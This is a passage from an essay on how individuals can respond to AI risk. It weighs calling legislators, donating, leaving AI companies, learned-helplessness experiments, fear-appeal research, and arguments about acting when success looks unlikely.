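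Suppose 30 callers, each contributing equally, raise a legislator's chance of voting for a state bill by 12 percentage points, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that this legislator's vote decides the bill. Each call then has a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting the bill passed, which is 2,400 times the average voter's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. A state bill usually matters far less than the presidency, but the comparison suggests that people who vote but never contact their representatives may be neglecting the more effective option.

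The effect on AI legislation is probably smaller. Few companies have a reason to fight an anti-bullying bill, while AI companies employ lobbyists and spend millions on elections. A member of Congress also represents several times as many people as a state legislator, so each call counts for less. Wiblin says representatives take personal contact that requires effort very seriously, which is a reason to call or visit rather than sign a form letter.

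People with more money than time can donate. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that the AI evaluator METR has about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two per quarter. A donation therefore helps only as fast as METR can hire. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that campaign groups are among the most underfunded parts of the field and need money within weeks. Vael Gates used to run such a group and compiled the article largely from summaries the groups wrote about themselves, so donors should check its claims. Still, one volunteer's work is more likely to make a difference in a small group, which is less likely than a large organisation to have spare capacity.

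### Leaving or staying at an AI company

Employees of frontier companies have much more influence than most people, and they disagree about how to use it. Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton left Anthropic. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged everyone at frontier companies who prioritises safety to leave.

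Someone who resigns from an AI company withdraws their work and may also send a message. The lost work usually matters less than the message, because the company can hire somebody else. In Greenblatt's formula for the speed of AI research, losing a tenth of all research labour slows progress by less than 6%, and losing a third slows it by about 20%. AI systems already do some of that labour, so losing a tenth of the human researchers would slow progress even less. This fits Karnofsky's estimate that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his fears avoided AI companies.

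A message can matter much more. Two days after Coxon resigned, a stranger cited the resignation in an open letter to Congress, Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, which 233 people signed. The letter was a tiny part of the response Coxon got. But this case is a poor guide to what the next person can expect, because news organisations lose interest in repeated resignations and most people who leave a company attract little attention.

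Karnofsky, whose finances are tied to Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that he would like AI to progress more slowly but thinks a mass withdrawal would do more harm than good. Staff at a leading company can develop cheap safety measures that rivals copy, try out policies that regulators later require, and learn what the most powerful models can do. He grants that people outside the companies can have just as much impact.

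Whether an employee should leave an AI company depends a good deal on the job. When a researcher who makes models more capable leaves, the race loses a little labour until the company finds a replacement, whereas a safety researcher's replacement may be less careful or less willing to object. The case for leaving is therefore stronger for capability researchers, unless the safety researcher's work mainly helps the company look responsible or management ignores it.

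Karnofsky's estimate covers people who quietly stay away, but employees can also threaten to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within a week. Employees who want a company to slow down could make a similar threat, for example to leave if it abandoned its waiting period. The group would need to include enough people the company can't easily replace, and their leverage will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

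## When giving up is reasonable

A person can accept that a phone call sometimes changes a legislator's vote and still never make one. They may believe that a call about AI won't work, feel too overwhelmed to make it, or decide to spend the hour with their children. People call all three "helplessness", although the first is a belief, the second is a feeling and the third is a decision.

Believing that nothing will help, feeling helpless, and not acting can each occur without the other two. A safety researcher may know from her test results that her work helps and still feel that nothing she does matters. A nurse may think that campaigns for AI laws work, feel calm, and leave them to other people because her patients need her. A retired engineer may be sure that nothing will help but cheerfully join a march to keep his daughter company.

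Only the belief can be true or false, and evidence can show which. The feeling can still be a poor guide to the facts. Whether the decision is reasonable depends on what else the person could do, so the nurse may be right to stay out of AI policy even though she thinks it can succeed.

### How dogs and rats give up

The best-known research on helplessness began with an experiment on dogs. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, strapped each of 16 dogs into a hammock and gave it 64 electric shocks through its hind feet. Eight of the dogs could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other eight got shocks of the same average length, but their panels did nothing, and most of them stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. A third group of eight dogs got no shocks.

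A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box with a barrier across the middle. The lights went out, and ten seconds later the floor gave a shock, which the dog could escape by jumping the barrier. Each dog had ten trials of up to a minute.

| First day | Average time to jump | Average failures in ten trials | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks they could stop | 27 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
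| No shocks | 26 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Shocks they couldn't stop | 48 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

The first group had as much shock as the last, so shock alone didn't make the dogs passive. Five of the six passive dogs failed every trial when the experimenters tested them again a week later. In a second experiment, dogs that had already learned to jump the barrier did not become passive after shocks they couldn't stop. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that people, too, did worse on solvable tasks after a noise they couldn't turn off or problems with no solution.

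Seligman and Maier thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered and expected the same in the box. Almost fifty years later, Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned helplessness at fifty*, wrote that this theory "got it backward". They now think that prolonged suffering produces passivity without any learning, through a region of the brainstem. What an animal learns is that it has control, and the part of the brain that detects control, in the prefrontal cortex, then suppresses the passivity. (Animals aren't passive from the start, as seven of the eight dogs with no earlier shocks show.)

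The evidence for the new theory comes mostly from rats that could stop shocks by turning a wheel. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes experiments in which researchers silenced the control-detecting region during the shocks. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had had no control. When the researchers activated the region in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, those rats later escaped well.

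These results may not tell us much about people who have worried about AI for years. In animals, the effects of uncontrollable shock usually last only two or three days, although five dogs were still passive after a week. Control over the shock also failed to protect female rats, which seem to learn to turn the wheel as a habit.

The research is more useful for its definition of control. Baratta and colleagues say an animal has no control over an outcome if nothing it can do changes the chance of that outcome. By that definition, the dogs in the hammock were right to stop pressing the panel. Their mistake was to do nothing in the box, where jumping worked. Some jumped and escaped a shock, then sat through the next one.

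Someone who has watched years of AI summits achieve little may be in the position of the dog in the hammock or the dog in the box, and would probably feel the same in either. Telling pessimists that they are suffering from learned helplessness therefore doesn't refute their view. An optimist's feeling of control doesn't prove that they have any, either, since the rats with the activated brain region had the resilience that normally comes with control but had never had control. Passivity may be the brain's default after long suffering, but that has no bearing on what people should assume about AI before they have looked at the evidence.

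The dogs do illustrate a practical danger of giving up, since an animal that never jumps can't find out that jumping works. People, unlike the dogs, can watch what happens to others who keep trying.

### Fear and advice

Campaigners also worry that frightening people about AI will paralyse them. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of when this happens. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the danger is and whether it threatens them. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. Those who think they can act effectively try to control the danger. The rest try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or denying the danger. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the model, warns that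 frightening messages without advice can therefore backfire.

This suggests another explanation for why Oliver's trainers at the gym dismissed the danger from AI in thirty seconds. They may have found the evidence weak, but they may also have denied the danger because they felt helpless to do anything about it.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Mike Allen, 2000) combined the available experiments and found that strong fear changed behaviour most when people also heard that they could do something effective, and made them most defensive when they didn't. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the average person who got the message ahead of about 61% of those who didn't.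 Messages had weaker effects when they didn't tell people they could do something effective, but the study found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Both findings can be true, since a person may react defensively and still move a little towards the advice.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined two kinds of encouragement separately. Messages that told people the advice works had an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't. Telling people they were capable of following the advice made no detectable difference. This suggests that someone warning a friend about AI should spend less time saying "you can do it" and more time explaining why calling a legislator might work.

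But about 80% of the messages in that analysis were about health, and a vaccine protects the person who gets it. A letter about an AI bill protects the writer only if the bill passes, which depends mostly on other people. For messages about the environment or society, which are probably closer to AI, Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06, based on 11 comparisons. Campaigners also have a reason to say their advice works whether or not it does.

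In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57% of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 30% felt they had some, and 13% felt they had more. The share who wanted more control rose six percentage points from 2024, to 61%. The question was about AI in people's own lives, so someone could feel powerless to avoid chatbots at work and still think voters can influence AI policy.

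Such feelings partly reflect how institutions use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment, participants who read about a government that relied heavily on AI agreed more strongly that government could no longer work without it. Those who read about AI decisions that citizens could hardly challenge felt less able to contest an official decision. These beliefs were associated with lower trust and a stronger sense of lost control. For the second group, a working right of appeal would be a better remedy than reassurance.

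Feeling powerless doesn't seem to have stopped people from wanting action. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down. Such support would be surprising from a fatalistic public, although supporting a policy in a poll takes far less effort than campaigning for it.

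### When trying costs something

A common argument against giving up, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that if doing nothing is certain to end in disaster, any action that might help and takes little effort or money is worth taking. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, because one option is sometimes better than the other and never worse.

| | Something can work | Nothing can work |
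|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Lower risk | Same risk |
| **Do nothing** | Same risk | Same risk |

This is correct, but the table leaves out what the person gives up by acting. Even a small sacrifice makes doing nothing the better choice in the right-hand column, so the person has to weigh the two columns by how likely they are. A patient with terminal cancer may reasonably refuse a treatment with a 1% chance of success if it would ruin the months that remain.

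As with voting, how much sacrifice is worthwhile depends on whether the person counts the benefit to others. In the earlier illustration, one more full-time worker lowered the risk that AI kills everyone by 1.4 in a million. American government departments value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which makes the reduction in the worker's own risk of dying worth about $18. That is too little to justify changing careers, so someone who cares only about their own survival can rationally give up.

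The table also has no column for actions that backfire. An attack on an AI company's staff, for example, would injure or kill people and discredit the peaceful campaigners who might have got a law passed. This omission matters most to people who are nearly certain of disaster, because they may think they have nothing to lose when a reckless act can still reduce humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 4%.

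The dominance argument also leaves out better uses of the same effort. Signing a petition takes five minutes and might conceivably help, so the argument favours signing it. It favours signing the next one for the same reason, and 200 petitions would take nearly 17 hours. Somebody who spent those hours preparing for one meeting with a legislator would probably achieve more, but the argument provides no way to compare the two.

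With these additions, an action is worth taking when

*qB* − *hH* > *c*

where *q* and *h* are the chances that it does good and harm, and *B* and *H* are the sizes of that good and harm. The cost, *c*, covers everything the person gives up, including the best other use of their time. The dominance argument works only when *h* and *c* are both zero.

For a particular person, not acting is rational when no action open to them passes this test. That can happen in several ways:

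- They have looked for useful actions, and each seems at least as likely to do harm as good. A person who accepts the argument from cluelessness would say this of every action.
- The cost to them is unusually high, perhaps because they have a sick child or are close to a breakdown.
- Their effort would do more good elsewhere, as the nurse's might.
- They expect a better opportunity later, and acting now would use up the money or energy they will need. Karnofsky's call to vigilance in 2021 assumed something like this, but it is harder to defend if little time is left.

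Only the first of these conditions requires any pessimism about AI, and it also requires some searching, because a person who has never looked can't know that there is nothing to find. An afternoon of looking takes little effort. Most of these conditions can change. The child may recover, or a bill may come up for a close vote. A person who has stopped for a good reason can usually say what would make them start again. If they can't think of anything, they may have stopped because of how they feel.

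### Working for a cause that will probably fail

Some people act even though they expect to fail. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. Despite the date, only the title and one answer in the post were jokes. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time, and that people should therefore aim to die with more dignity. He measured dignity by the odds of survival, so he wanted people to keep trying to improve those odds rather than accept death.

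More exactly, he measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. On this scale, a pessimist can see progress that would be lost if the chance were rounded to zero.

Someone who knows how much each action would raise the chance of survival will rank the actions the same way whether they use probability or bits. The unit mainly affects how much progress they seem to be making. But counting in bits can mislead them when they compare AI with other causes. With eight billion people alive, gaining the first of those bits saves about eight million lives in expectation, and gaining the second saves about 1.3 billion.

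Yudkowsky talked about dignity because he thought people who need to expect success tend to deceive themselves. When a plan looks hopeless, they assume whatever would make it work and carry on. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, is planning for a situation that has a 0.8% chance of being real. Yudkowsky also warned readers not to abandon ordinary ethics out of desperation. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a reader's summary, treats dignity as a way around the human tendency to do nothing when the odds are very poor, instead of doing whatever has the best chance.

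Another reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the aim but argues that the slogan is depressing and so unlikely to improve anyone's odds. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. The disagreement is about what motivates people, which may differ from person to person. The research on fear suggests that a slogan that presumes failure would work poorly on the general public, since messages worked better when they told people that the advice would help.

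Hope may be able to motivate people without the self-deception that worries Yudkowsky. Philosophers have often defined hope as wanting something and thinking it possible but uncertain. In *How We Hope* (2013), Adrienne Martin objects that two people can fit this definition equally well but differ in how hopeful they are. She imagines two cancer patients who join a trial of an experimental drug. Both want to be cured and put the chance below 1%, but only one is sustained by the hope of a cure. In Martin's view, that patient doesn't raise her estimate but treats the small chance as good enough to justify thinking about a cure, feeling encouraged by it and making some plans around it.

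Andrew Chignell, another philosopher, explains the difference between hope and despair by what people focus on. Two people may want the same outcome and give it the same odds, but the one who hopes tends to focus on the fact that it is possible, while the one who despairs tends to focus on how unlikely it is. Neither is mistaken about the facts. On either account, a person who thinks humanity has a 5% chance of survival can hope for it without inflating that estimate.

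This kind of hope has to stay separate from planning. A patient who hopes for a cure should still write a will, and a government that hopes alignment will be easy should still prepare for it to be hard. Hope makes it easier to keep working on something that already passes the test above, but it can't make a useless action useful.

### Living as if there will be a future

When Mowshowitz wrote *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* in 2023, he thought it very likely that AI would destroy everything of value if people built a sufficiently capable system soon. He still told readers to save for retirement, avoid large debts other than a mortgage, and have children if they wanted them, because "Normal Life is Worth Living".

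His main reason is that a normal future might still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will suffer if it does. Employees of RAND, the research organisation that helped to plan American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they expected to die in a nuclear war. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will die within ten years still has a 70% chance of needing money afterwards. They also gain little by spending all their money now. Mowshowitz thinks living as though there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty. In the United States, people who need their retirement savings early can usually withdraw them for a 10% penalty plus tax.

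Mowshowitz also argues on practical grounds that exhausted and frightened people are less useful. Someone who stays healthy, sane and solvent can act if they later get a chance to make a difference. He warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up making it more capable, and advises against investing in any AI company that might be short of money. He would still rather "go down fighting" than give up, so his advice is compatible with Yudkowsky's.

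Some of the details are out of date. He recommended learning to code, and AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies. But the general advice doesn't depend on transformative AI being far away. Even Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of AI research, the end of 2028, leaves about two years, which is long enough for reckless spending or constant panic to do damage.

A person can also accept that disaster may come, as C. S. Lewis recommended in his 1948 essay *On Living in an Atomic Age*. He reminded readers that they were mortal before anyone invented the atomic bomb, and hoped that the bomb, if it came, would find them "doing sensible and human things" such as teaching, reading and playing tennis. This is good advice about the feeling of helplessness, because fear alone doesn't make anyone safer.

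Acceptance is less convincing as a reason not to act. A person who dies usually leaves others to carry on what they cared about, but human extinction would leave nobody, so accepting one's own death doesn't settle how to respond to the possible death of everyone. People can also accept an outcome and still try to influence it. In Cicero's *On Ends*, a Stoic compares living well to archery, in which the archer's task is to do everything possible to aim straight, whether or not the arrow hits the target.

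Lewis's readers had more influence over nuclear weapons than they might have thought. In the 1950s, scientists and ordinary citizens campaigned against nuclear tests because radioactive fallout was spreading around the world. They still had time for leisure while they campaigned. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.
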